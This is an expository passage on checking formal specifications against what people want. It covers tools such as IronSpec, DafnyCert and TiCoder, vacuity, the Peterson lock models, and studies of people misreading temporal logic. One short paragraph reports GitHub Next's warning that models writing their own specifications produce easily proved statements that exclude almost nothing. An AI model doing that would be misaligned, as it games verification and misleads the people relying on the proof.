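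In a CLEVER task, the program has to write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 0 becomes "db0db". The specification also accepts "db/db" for 0. It converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0", and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the true result would be negative. The code for "/" is one less than the code for "0", so "/" counts as the digit 0. Changing one character of the right answer exposed the fault. Random strings would probably have missed it, because they would almost never begin and end with "db". Both specifications are easy to misread, since their formulas mean something slightly different from what a reader would expect.

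The expected outputs in these tests came from the benchmarks' own examples and reference programs. Feng and colleagues also tested specifications that a language model had written for the VERINA tasks, using examples from the same model. Seven specifications were wrong or stricter than the task, and the tests caught two. The five they missed were all too strong. Three wrongly limited the output in an edge case that none of the model's examples covered. The other two added a requirement, such as a rule for breaking ties, to make the answer unique. The third check may encourage this, because it treats any second acceptable output as a fault. Feng and Sergey acknowledge that the check does not suit tasks with several right answers, and suggest letting the user state which outputs count as equivalent.

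### Tests of specifications for verified systems

Benchmark tasks are small, but in *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues tested 14 Dafny specifications, six of which came from open-source verified systems. These systems included an encryption library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a file server called daisy-nfsd, and QBFT, a protocol by which computers agree on the next block of a blockchain. The other eight specifications were small and contained deliberate errors. IronSpec's three methods together led the researchers to ten specification bugs, with at least one in each of the six systems.

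The first method is an automatic sanity check that needs no examples. It inspects the text of a specification and flags it if the conditions on the output ignore the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. These flags led to the discovery of five of the ten bugs. In the AWS library, the specification of the top-level encryption method was so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass verification. The actual program appeared to be correct. The check can detect unconstrained output but not an incorrect constraint.

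The second method is to write tests by hand. The tester picks an input and an output, decides whether the specification should accept or reject the pair, and uses the verifier to try to prove that it does. One proof can cover a range of values. A failed proof doesn't show that the specification is wrong, because the verifier may have needed more help, so the tester then tries to prove the opposite.

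This method found three bugs in QBFT. Two were in the environment assumptions about what a dishonest computer can do. One wrongly stopped a dishonest computer from copying signatures out of certain messages, and the other let it send honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The third was in the specification of a function that supplies new blocks. That specification was so weak that even an honest computer could propose a block that already carried a full set of signatures. The safety proof still passed because the errors cancelled out. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the limit on copying, the proof failed, and they found a concrete sequence of events in which the system was unsafe.

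The third method, mutation testing, makes small changes to the specification and checks whether the existing program still passes verification. For example, the one-way specification of common elements allows the empty list for any inputs. A tool might change its "if" into "if and only if". The new specification is stricter, but a program that returns all the common elements still meets it. The tool reports this to the developer, who decides whether the behaviours that only the original allows, such as returning the empty list, are acceptable. IronSpec discards changes that make the specification weaker or vacuous, since the program would pass those anyway.

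Mutation testing led to the other two bugs. In daisy-nfsd, a program that always reported an error would have met the specifications of two operations, a weakness the developers already knew about. Across all 14 specifications, 61 changes survived the filters, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms because the original specification was weaker on purpose. Eleven of the false alarms concerned the QBFT attackers and were still useful, because they made the testers wonder whether the attackers were too restricted.

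Here the program serves as a rough oracle, on the assumption that its author understood what people wanted. The tool may therefore miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. Ten confirmed bugs in six systems are good evidence that experts' specifications contain errors that reading alone had missed, but they don't indicate how many remain. The work also took human time, from an hour or two for the daisy-nfsd bug to several days to write a full set of tests for the largest systems.

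### Changing the program instead

Other tools alter the program instead of the specification. If the altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to exclude it. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied 40 kinds of alteration to 794 Dafny programs. They examined by hand some of the altered programs that still passed and found five weak specifications.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the manual work by also searching for an input on which the original program and an altered program that passes verification give different outputs. Such an input proves that the specification allows more than one output. For example, one task asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the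 original program returns 462, but an altered program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Of 3,910 specifications classified, 3,323, or 85%, allow more than one output for some input. Most of them come from a benchmark for which a language model wrote weak specifications on purpose, so the 85% is not an estimate of how often specifiers make mistakes. The 218 specifications that human annotators had labelled are more informative. Of those labelled strong, 19 turned out to allow more than one output.

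Because nobody supplies an expected outcome in this method, it cannot detect a specification that allows only one output when that output is wrong. Silva and colleagues found one such specification among the 218. The method also cannot show whether a second output is a fault. For example, the repaired specification for the restaurant bill allows three different outputs for 100 cents, all of them correct.

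### Arm's processor specification

The expected outcomes can also come from tests that people wrote for another purpose. Arm designs processors, and its manuals describe what each instruction should do. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Alastair Reid, 2016) reports on a five-year project to turn this description into a specification that a computer can execute. Reid then ran the specification on Arm's internal test suites, which engineers had developed for checking processors.

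The specification and the tests separately described how the processor should behave, so a mistake in one was less likely to be repeated in the other. When they disagreed, either could be wrong, and the project found errors in both. Few specifiers have tests like these to check against, because they exist only where people have already spent years testing the same kind of product. Such tests also cover only the situations that the test engineers included, and Reid later proved general properties of the v8-M specification.

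## What does proving properties of a specification show?

An engineer who animates a specification judges only the states they visit, but a proof can cover them all. The statement to prove can be a sanity property, which is one that should follow from a correct specification. For the three-floor lift whose specification let the car leave with its door open, one such property is that the car never changes floors while its door is open. There are more than a thousand ways to take ten steps, but the lift has only 3 × 2 = 6 states. A model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, can examine all six almost instantly. It would report a counterexample with two steps, "open" and then "up".

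Unlike IronSpec's automatic check, a sanity property like this one has to come from somebody who knows about lifts.

### Five checks

| Check | What a tool has to show | Example for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one behaviour satisfies all the conditions | "The door stays closed" contradicts "the door opens once a minute" |
| Realisability | Some program can meet the conditions whatever the environment does | No program can switch on a light exactly one second before each button press |
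| Non-vacuity | The condition in an "if … then" statement can arise | "If the car is moving, the door is closed" holds trivially if the car can never move |
| Expected consequence | Every allowed behaviour has a certain property | The car never changes floors while its door is open |
| Reachability | Some allowed behaviour contains a certain scenario | A passenger can get in at floor 0 and out at floor 2 |

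The rule about the light is consistent because somebody might happen to press the button one second after the light comes on, but it is unrealisable because a program can't foresee the press. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2006) describes the textbook way to show that a list of properties is consistent, which is to build a working model and prove that it has all of them. If the model also responds to every possible input, it shows that the list is realisable, since the model is a program with all the listed properties.

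Checking expected consequences and checking reachability detect opposite faults. Let A again be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and W the set that people want. Let Q be the set of behaviours with some property that every wanted behaviour has, so that W ⊆ Q. To check this expected consequence, the tool tries to prove A ⊆ Q. If it finds an allowed behaviour outside Q, that behaviour is also outside W, so the specification is too weak. To check reachability, the tool looks for an allowed behaviour that contains a given scenario. If people want the scenario to be possible and no allowed behaviour contains it, the specification is too strong.

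The fewer behaviours a specification allows, the easier it is to prove that all of them satisfy an expected property (A ⊆ Q). An inconsistent specification allows none, so every expected property follows from it. A specifier who only proves such properties can therefore prove many of them even when the specification mistakenly excludes the troublesome cases.

### A model that could not represent deadlock

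Zave and Nelson made this mistake while modelling the Peterson lock, a 1981 algorithm that lets two programs share a resource, such as a file, without using it at the same time. A program acquires the lock before using the resource and releases it afterwards. They followed a lecture by the computer scientist Maurice Herlihy, which builds up to the Peterson lock through two simpler, flawed locks. They wrote their models in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for counterexamples.

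Lock 1 has a flag for each program. A program that calls the lock raises its flag and may use the resource when no other flag is up. It lowers its flag when it unlocks. If both programs raise their flags before either starts using the resource, they deadlock, because each waits forever for the other to lower its flag.

The first model had three actions: a program calls the lock, the lock lets a program in, and a program unlocks. Zave and Nelson asked the tool to check three requirements:

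- The two programs never use the resource at the same time.
- There is never a deadlock.
- Every program that waits eventually gets in.

The tool reported all three as verified, although Lock 1 can deadlock. The fault was in the definition of a run, which required one of the three actions to happen at every step. In a deadlock none of them can happen, so a sequence of steps that ends in deadlock did not count as a run. The definition therefore already guaranteed the second requirement, that some action is always possible.

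Zave and Nelson discovered the problem by asking the tool for a run with contention, in which both programs wait at once. This should be ordinary for a lock, but the tool found no such run. They added a "do nothing" action, available only when no other action is possible, so that a deadlock became a run that does nothing forever. The tool then correctly found that Lock 1 violates the second and third requirements.

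In Lock 2, a program that calls the lock becomes the "polite" one and has to wait until the other program calls the lock and becomes polite instead. The model of Lock 2 passed every earlier check, but Zave and Nelson still found it strange and thought of two more scenarios that ought to be possible. The table shows all four scenarios they used to test how the user programs, which are the lock's environment, could behave.

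| Scenario | Lock | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs ask for the lock at some time | 1 | Possible | – |
| Both programs wait at the same time | 1 | Impossible | The model excluded deadlocks |
| One program stops for good and the other keeps using the resource | 2 | Impossible | The lock works only if the programs take turns |
| Neither program ever asks for the lock | 2 | Impossible | The model forced the programs to ask |

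The last two results are connected because the model allowed "do nothing" only when no other action was available. A program that isn't using the lock can always call it, so the model forced each program to call the lock again, which released the other program and hid the flaw in Lock 2. Zave and Nelson corrected this by allowing programs not to call the lock.

The Peterson lock combines the two designs. A program gets in if the other's flag is down or the other is the one that yields. The lock passed all the checks and met all the requirements. Zave and Nelson also removed the locking mechanism and showed that the specification (S), together with the model of the user programs (E), implies the requirements (R), which is the E, S ⊢ R argument of the Jackson–Zave framework.

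Seven of the 12 checks found a problem: four of the seven automated checks and three of the five manual ones. One automated check found that the first model allowed a program to unlock while the lock could also let it in a second time. A manual check found that the deadlock requirement referred to the lock's internal state, so it would have changed with each new design.

The success rate of seven in 12 comes from one classroom example, so it can't be used to predict the rate in other projects. Zave and Nelson knew from the lecture that Locks 1 and 2 had flaws, though they report that they made all the modelling errors themselves. The example is better evidence about which checks are worth making, because three of the four scenarios revealed a fault in a model whose requirements the tool had verified.

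"Verified" here also means only that the Alloy tool found no counterexample in runs up to a set length, which is ten steps by default. In the last version of the Peterson lock, the two programs need eight steps to use the resource once each, so Zave and Nelson raised the limit to 16.

### Properties that pass for trivial reasons

Vacuity is a common cause of misleading success. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Both claims summarize their experience, so the 20% is a rough figure for first runs, before engineers have corrected the early mistakes.

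Vacuity does not always indicate a problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. Suppose a lift specification says that an alarm sounds if the door is open while the car is moving, and also that the door is never open while the car is moving. The second rule makes the alarm rule vacuous, but an engineer may want to keep the alarm rule in case the equipment fails.

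People can see that these two rules interact without building a lift. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with such cases, where people want to check a specification before there is a system to compare it with. Researchers had mostly studied vacuity in formulas checked against a system, and it was unclear how to define vacuity without one.

A simple precaution is to check that the condition in each "if … then" property can arise. This is easy to forget when a name hides the condition. *A Case for Specification Validation* (Heimdahl, 2008) describes a project in which engineers gave names such as "When Lateral Mode Manually Selected" to complicated conditions and then used the names in hundreds of properties. If one of those conditions had been self-contradictory, every property that began with it would have passed.

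### Requirements for a flight guidance system

*Proving the Shalls*, by Miller and colleagues, describes a project in which engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins worked with the University of Minnesota and NASA on a flight guidance system. Such a system calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to reach the state the pilot wants. The team studied the part that decides which modes are active, such as the mode for following a chosen heading. They designed the system to be typical of real ones in size and complexity, but it was not a product.

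The team wrote requirements in English, each stating what the system "shall" do. They then hand-built an executable model with 41 inputs and 29 outputs, which filled about 160 pages. They ran simulations throughout and corrected the errors they found. Finally, they translated each English requirement into a formula and used a model checker to see whether the model satisfied it.

Miller and colleagues report that the model checker revealed several errors that simulation had missed. Some allowed two modes to be active at once, or none when one had to be active. One class of errors arose when several inputs changed in the same step, for instance when the pilot pressed a switch just as the system picked up a navigation signal. Twenty-one inputs were relevant to these errors. If each can change or stay the same, a single step has 2²¹ combinations, or about two million, and a person running simulations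 will try very few of them. The team gave the events an order of priority and checked all the properties again.

Sometimes the error was in the requirement rather than the model. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects the heading mode if it is not already selected. The model checker found two exceptions. A higher-priority event could arrive at the same moment, and the inactive one of the system's two identical halves ignores the switch. The team added both exceptions to the requirement. According to Heimdahl, existing flight guidance systems already handled both cases correctly although no specification mentioned them, so the engineers who wrote the software evidently knew what to do.

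The team also tried to prove that the system always responds to a pilot's input, because pilots can misjudge which mode they are in when a switch has no visible effect. The proof failed for the switch that turns the guidance display on and off, because pressing it did nothing when the display was on and the aircraft was flying too fast. The proof succeeded once the team recorded this case as an exception, but it did not show whether pilots would be content with that exception.

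The final model satisfied all 281 properties, and checking them took less than an hour on an ordinary computer of the time. Translating a requirement into a formula usually took a few minutes, while building the model took several weeks. Satisfying every property means little by itself, because the team changed the model or the requirement whenever the two disagreed. The disagreements are the useful result, but Miller and colleagues don't report how many there were. Heimdahl writes that proving the properties led the team to modify virtually all of the original English requirements. He concludes that a program derived directly from the formulas, without the model to check them against, would have been "grossly incorrect".

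### Twelve bugs in Arm's specification

Arm's specification of v8-M, a design for small processors in networked devices, is a harder test because engineers had already run it against the company's large test suites. The specification has more than 15,000 lines and describes over 300 instructions. In *Who guards the guards?*, Reid (2017) wrote properties of the processor as a whole and used a solver to prove them or find counterexamples automatically. Reid drew the properties from English rules in Arm's manual, recently discovered bugs and conversations with the processor's designers.

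One rule concerns "lockup", a state in which the processor stops because of a fault it cannot report. The manual lists four ways out: two kinds of reset, a halt for debugging, and an interruption with higher priority. Reid restates this as a rule about single steps: if the processor is in lockup before a step but not after it, one of these four events happened during the step. This short rule applies to everything the processor can do, so it can expose a mistake anywhere in the 15,000 lines.

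Reid also tried the method on a bug that the designers had recently found. They explained how to recognise the bug, but not its cause. After certain interruptions, the processor failed to record which of its memory stacks the interrupted program was using. Reid wrote a property that required the correct record, and the solver produced a counterexample that the designers accepted as a possible symptom of their bug. The property held once Reid had applied their correction. This test is fairly convincing, but it covers only one bug.

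The work uncovered 12 bugs that the earlier testing had missed, two of them affecting security, and Arm fixed them all. Many involved rare combinations of events, such as a fault that occurs while the processor is already responding to another fault. None had reached an actual processor, because Arm's engineers also had the test suites and the English text to guide them. Programmers or verifiers who relied only on the formal text would not have had that protection.

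The 12 bugs show that properties can find errors that extensive testing misses, but not how many errors remain. Reid deliberately wrote no properties about single instructions, such as whether "add" really adds, and left those to tests. Some properties also failed for reasons Reid could not trace.

### Who checks the sanity properties?

A sanity property is also a formal statement, so it may be wrong too. Checking it with further properties would lead to the same regress as checking one specification with another.

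Properties can be wrong, as were the requirement about the heading switch and several that Reid worked with. One of the manual's rules makes five statements about how a processor enters lockup. One of these had been true of an earlier version but was now false. Another gave a memory address that was correct for the debugger but differed by four from the program's. A third had at least three possible readings, and Reid had to ask the designers which one they meant.

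The regress stops because people can learn from a failed proof even when the property is wrong. If A ⊆ Q fails, the tool supplies a behaviour that the specification allows and the property forbids. Either people want that behaviour and the property is wrong, or they don't and the specification is too weak. Somebody can decide which by looking at the behaviour, as they would in an animation, without writing a third formula. The team discovered this way that the heading requirement had two exceptions.

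This redundancy does not reveal a mistake that the specification and the property share. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Two precautions make it less likely.

Short properties are easier for experts to check. Reid wanted a set of properties that Arm's designers could review and remember, which nobody could do with 15,000 lines of specification. But a property may be short because it leaves out exceptions. The corrected heading requirement, for example, is longer and harder to read than the original.

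It also helps if different people write the specification and the property, or at least if the two describe the system differently. Many rules in Arm's manual restated the formal specification in much the same structure, and Reid found these of little use because they were likely to repeat the specification's mistakes.

Having a second person formalize the same requirement can reveal that people read it differently. In *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, Easterbrook and Callahan (1997) gave four people, two of them experts in the field, an English requirement for International Space Station software about when a set of devices should switch to their backups. Each person wrote it as a table of conditions, and all four tables were different. If the requirement had one intended meaning, at least three of the four people had misread it, including at least one expert. Any one of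 the tables might have looked reasonable on its own. By comparing them, Easterbrook and Callahan could see where the readings differed, discuss each difference and write a combined version, which they described only as what they currently believed the requirement meant.

They then used an automated tool to check a formal model of the requirements for consistency. The tool found violations, but these had the same cause as the ambiguities that the four tables had already exposed. In this case, writing the formulas revealed more than checking them did. The evidence is limited to one requirement and four people, but the flight guidance team also corrected many requirements while formalising them.

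Independent authors can still make the same mistake. All four people worked from the same English sentence, and if it had omitted a condition, four careful translations would probably have omitted it too. In the flight guidance project, the model and the formulas came from the same list of requirements.

A proof about a model also cannot reveal that the model misrepresents the world. Each action in Zave and Nelson's models happens in a single indivisible step. Calling the Peterson lock changes two pieces of memory, but real processors usually guarantee only that a change to one piece is indivisible. No property of the model could have exposed this mismatch, because the assumption was true within the model. Zave and Nelson noticed it by thinking about the hardware. They split the action in two, checked everything again, and found that the lock still worked.

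People also can't prove a property that they haven't thought of. A colleague who teaches formal methods told Zave and Nelson that many students write one or two simple properties, check them and conclude that their model is correct. Zave and Nelson suspect that the students couldn't think of any more. They recommend starting from the environment, since it gives people "something real to think about". Contention between two programs is obvious to anyone who has considered why programs need a lock, but if nobody had asked for that scenario, the first model of Lock 1 would still have had its three verified requirements.

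## Can the people who want the system check its specification themselves?

The people who want a system usually know its environment better than the specifier does. A building manager can say what a lift should do when somebody holds the door open, and needs no logic to say it. Projects therefore often ask such people to approve the specification. How much their approval is worth depends partly on what they looked at. For the rule that a lift never moves with its door open, a reviewer might see any of these:

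- the formula, always(moving ⇒ closed);
- a translation, "whenever the car is moving, the door is closed";
- a concrete case, in which the door is open at floor 0 and the car starts to rise, with the question whether this should be possible.

The people who want the system can check the formula themselves only if they know the notation. Those who don't can read a translation, but it may not mean the same as the formula. They can also judge individual behaviours, such as those shown in an animation, without needing the notation or a translation, but they then check only one behaviour at a time.

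### Misreading temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes behaviour as a sequence of steps, using operators such as "always", "eventually", "after" (meaning "in the next step") and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand it. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

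The study used a first round with 90 students to find revealing questions. It then tested 57 students taking a logic course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before and, later, 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
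| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, but the reading errors matter more for review. Several came up repeatedly:

| Formula | Misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red until Blue | Red may stay on for ever | Blue must come on at some point |
| Red until Blue | Red goes off when Blue comes on | Red may stay on |
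| Red ⇒ after(after(after(Red))) | Whenever Red is on, it is on three steps later | This holds for the first step only |
| always(Red ⇒ (after(not Red) and after(after(Red)))) | Red blinks for ever | Red blinks for ever once it has come on, which it may never do |

The last two misreadings are dangerous in a review because the reader thinks the formula requires more than it does and may approve a specification that is too weak. For example, a light that never comes on satisfies the blinking rule vacuously.

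The researchers made similar mistakes when writing formulas. Asked to state that the red light is on in exactly one step, one researcher wrote eventually(Red and after(always(not Red))), which requires only that there be a last time the light is on. A light that flashes ten times and then stays off also satisfies this formula.

The participants worked on abstract formulas without a tool to check what the formulas meant, so error rates in real projects may be lower. Greenman and colleagues add that a tool would not catch every misreading, since the program and the formula may be wrong in the same way.

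### Judging whether a specification is right

Putting a formula into English is only part of checking it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment with a task closer to validation. Each of 62 adults saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification of the blue team's plans. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether the specification was too weak because it allowed a losing plan, or whether no plan could meet it.

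Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Most answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one shows that the specification allows some wanted behaviour, but a specification is valid only if every behaviour it allows is wanted (A ⊆ W).

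The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely. They were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not have helped anyone decide which of their approvals to trust.

The experiment also tested whether translating the formulas helped. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an English version with each condition on its own line, and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the notation was probably not the main obstacle. Even a reader who understands every line of a specification may not see what the lines permit together.

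The participants had never done this task before, and their only stake in the outcome was a small payment for each correct answer. People who review a system they know may do better, although familiarity can also mislead them. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to things in the real world, as formulas do in a specification with good designations.

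In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people engage more with the specification. Some participants had to produce example behaviours to support their judgement, and some of these also got feedback on their examples. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between these groups and a group that did neither. The earlier study used a different game, so the rise from its 45% average is weak evidence of improvement.

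Evidence of this kind is rare. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Some later work asks people for their opinions instead. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well specifications helped them understand a program and how well they captured its intended function. The students rated specifications from the SpecSyn tool about as highly as the reference ones. Because Siu's participants were so confident when they were wrong, these ratings are weak evidence that the students understood either set.

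### Experts and guided inspection

Experts reviewing short specifications at leisure also miss things. They had labelled the common-elements specification "strong" even though the empty list satisfies it. Lahiri reports that, across the whole evaluation that revealed this, automated tests found five problems the human labelling had missed: three wrongly labelled specifications and two made inconsistent by copy-and-paste errors. A person could check a specification this short by hand, trying altered outputs, but a request to rate its strength does not prompt anyone to try the empty list.

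An older experiment suggests that more specific instructions help. In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared three ways of inspecting requirements documents, with 48 graduate students in computer science working in teams of three. Some teams had no particular instructions, some had a general checklist, and in the rest each member had a "scenario", a set of questions aimed at a different class of faults. The scenario teams found about 35% more faults than the others, and their members were no worse at noticing faults outside their own class. The checklist teams did no better than those with no particular instructions. Team meetings brought no net gain, because teams discovered new faults there but failed to record about as many that individuals had already found.

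Some replications of the experiment did not find the same advantage, so the 35% is not necessarily typical. The students were also looking for faults in a document that described systems they did not themselves want. Still, the result fits the other evidence. "Can blue lose?" is a better question for a reviewer than "is this specification valid?", because to answer it the reviewer has to look for the bad case.

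### Choosing the cases for the reviewer

Hurley's participants had to find the revealing case themselves, but a tool can sometimes find it for them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates an example behaviour that satisfies a formula so that the formula's author can see whether they meant to allow it. The researchers used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, and report that it helped even though they had backgrounds in logic. However, an arbitrary example may well be behaviour that people want, in which case it doesn't reveal any mistake in the formula.

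TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, chooses examples on which different readings of a request disagree. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request, and several tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test scores min(p, f)/max(p, f). The score is 1 if the test splits the programs in half and 0 if they all agree.
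3. The user sees the test with the highest score and says whether the output is right. They can also answer that the input makes no sense for this program.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer, and asks again if necessary.

One request is for a function that returns true if a string consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Suppose the model writes three programs. One is correct, another also accepts "aa_bb_cc", and the third accepts both "aa_bb_cc" and "Hello_world". All three accept "aa_bb", so a question about that string would score 0. The test that "aa_bb_cc" should return true scores 1/2, because two programs pass it and one fails. If the user says this output is wrong, TiCoder discards both faulty programs.

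The approved tests also form a small specification, which the project can keep. But TiCoder can only use tests to distinguish between the programs it has. If those programs all share the same misreading of the request, every test that would reveal it scores 0, and the user may never see one.

### The TiCoder study

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine worked in academia. Each participant did three short tasks. Each task had one correct program and four faulty ones supplied by GPT-3.5, and participants had to pick the correct one or say there was none.

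| Help given | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|
| None: all five programs shown | 40% |
| TiCoder proposes an output, user judges it right or wrong | 84% |
| TiCoder gives an input, user supplies the output | 64% |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder and took about as long as they did without it.

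In one task, people answered differently depending on whether TiCoder proposed an output or asked them for it. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everybody agreed when TiCoder proposed 0, but when it asked for the output, half answered 0 and half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some people might also have agreed if TiCoder had proposed 3, which would be the same tendency to say yes that Siu and colleagues observed. However, everybody who saw the false proposal that "Hello_world" should return true rejected it.

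If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and say that users must be able to skip a question. In their larger simulation, a reference program answered in place of the user. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Human users would probably gain less, because a reference program never gives a wrong answer.

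The study is good evidence that well-chosen cases help people recognise a wish that somebody has already described to them. It didn't test whether such cases help people work out what they themselves want, because everyone received the task in writing and could ask about it. With only 15 people and three tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. Current models also get functions this small right far more often than GPT-3.5 did.

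In 2026 Lahiri still cited the study as the main evidence for this kind of interaction, but researchers have begun to apply related ideas to larger software. Microsoft Research's *DeepTest* (2026) infers specifications for existing software and generates tests from them. The tests can expose a bug in the software or show that the inferred specification is not what the user intended. Microsoft Research has used DeepTest on dozens of projects and fixed dozens of bugs. This shows that the method is useful to developers, but not how reliably developers notice a wrong specification.

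### Lawyers and the Catala language

In some fields, experts can work on the formal text itself. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for laws that define a calculation, such as tax and benefit laws. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each passage directly below it. A lawyer and a programmer can go through the file together and compare each passage with its code.

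Catala also follows the way laws are written. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. In most programming languages, the programmer would have to merge the two passages into a single condition that resembles neither. In Catala, the programmer writes the general rule and the exception separately, each in the same place as in the law.

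While formalising Section 121 and the rules for French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official program that calculates those benefits. They also report that the work led to useful discussions about what the legislators had intended. These are the language designers' own observations, not a controlled comparison with other methods.

Catala has advantages that most projects lack. The requirement is already written down, passage by passage, and lawyers are trained to notice what a passage implies for an unusual case. The official program also provided a second check on the results. A lawyer who approves the code confirms that it matches the law, but not that the law gives people what they want.

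### Designs for non-specialists and teams

Someone who asks an AI system for a web application usually has neither a statute nor a lawyer. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets such users state what they want by clicking on the application itself. In the paper's example, a user enters a valid promotional code in a shop, and the page shows the discount as applied, but the total does not change. The user selects the "Apply" button, the code box and the total, and states that pressing the button must update the total based on the code. The tool turns this into a query about the program's source code and checks it without running the application.

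Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications. Given constraints on the intended behaviour, FlowCheck found all 30 and raised no false alarms, while the best of three language models asked to look for bugs found 26. This tests the checker, but gives little evidence about whether users would think of the right constraints. Users may also state a constraint that is too weak. In the example, a program that used the promotional code to *raise* the total would satisfy the constraint, so the user would need to add a condition on the value.

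FlowCheck's constraint language is deliberately limited to things users can see or easily understand, such as buttons, displayed values and whether data is still there after a reload. Its constraints could fully express and check 11 of the 23 failures that Vir and colleagues had found in an earlier study of applications built with AI.

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (November 2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, is meant for teams of programmers. An AI system reads their code, asks them what they want and records the answers in plain language. Two reviewers must approve this record. The parts that can be formalised become a specification in Verus, a verification language for Rust programs, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets it. Tests cover the rest. If the specification contradicts itself, the tool returns the contradiction to the team, who decide how to resolve it.

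GitHub Next warns against letting a model write its own specification without people reviewing it in plain language, because the model tends to produce statements that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. It calls this "vibe verification". Such a review does not remove the danger entirely. One of GitHub Next's examples of a stated intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", which is true of a program that never gives anybody a token. Reviewers could easily approve that sentence while assuming that administrators will get their tokens.

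### What a signature is evidence of

A signature on PDD Kit's record is evidence about the plain-language text, because that is what the reviewers read. They have not been asked whether the Verus specification means the same thing, which they would have to understand the specification to judge. A lawyer's approval of a Catala file also covers the formal text, if the lawyer understood the code. A user who approves a set of TiCoder's tests is committed only to those cases.

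A signature is informative, even for text the signer has read, only if the signer would have refused to sign a wrong version. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of right specifications and 60% of wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the bias that Siu and colleagues found. The signature multiplies the odds that the specification is right by 80/60, or 4/3, which raises a 50% chance to 57%. A second signature from an equally good reviewer raises it to 64%, or less if both reviewers tend to misread the same sentence. If a reviewer approved only 20% of wrong specifications, one signature would raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

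Projects rarely know these rates, but they could estimate them. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned comparison of how well people and language models read specifications in two notations. It includes a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, to detect readers who answer from memory instead of from the text. A team could test its own reviewers by occasionally giving them an altered specification. If they approve it, their approval of the real one is very weak evidence that it captures what they want.

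## How do requirements engineers find out what people want?

Before writing a specification for reviewers to approve or reject, the writer has to find out what people want and what the environment is like. Software engineers call this work requirements engineering. In the Jackson–Zave framework, it supplies the requirement R and the environment assumptions E. Van Lamsweerde also includes changing the requirements, so the work continues after the first specification is ready.

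### Requirements faults on two spacecraft

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post, summarises a 1993 paper of the same name by Robyn Lutz. Lutz studied software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to a weakness in how people had worked.

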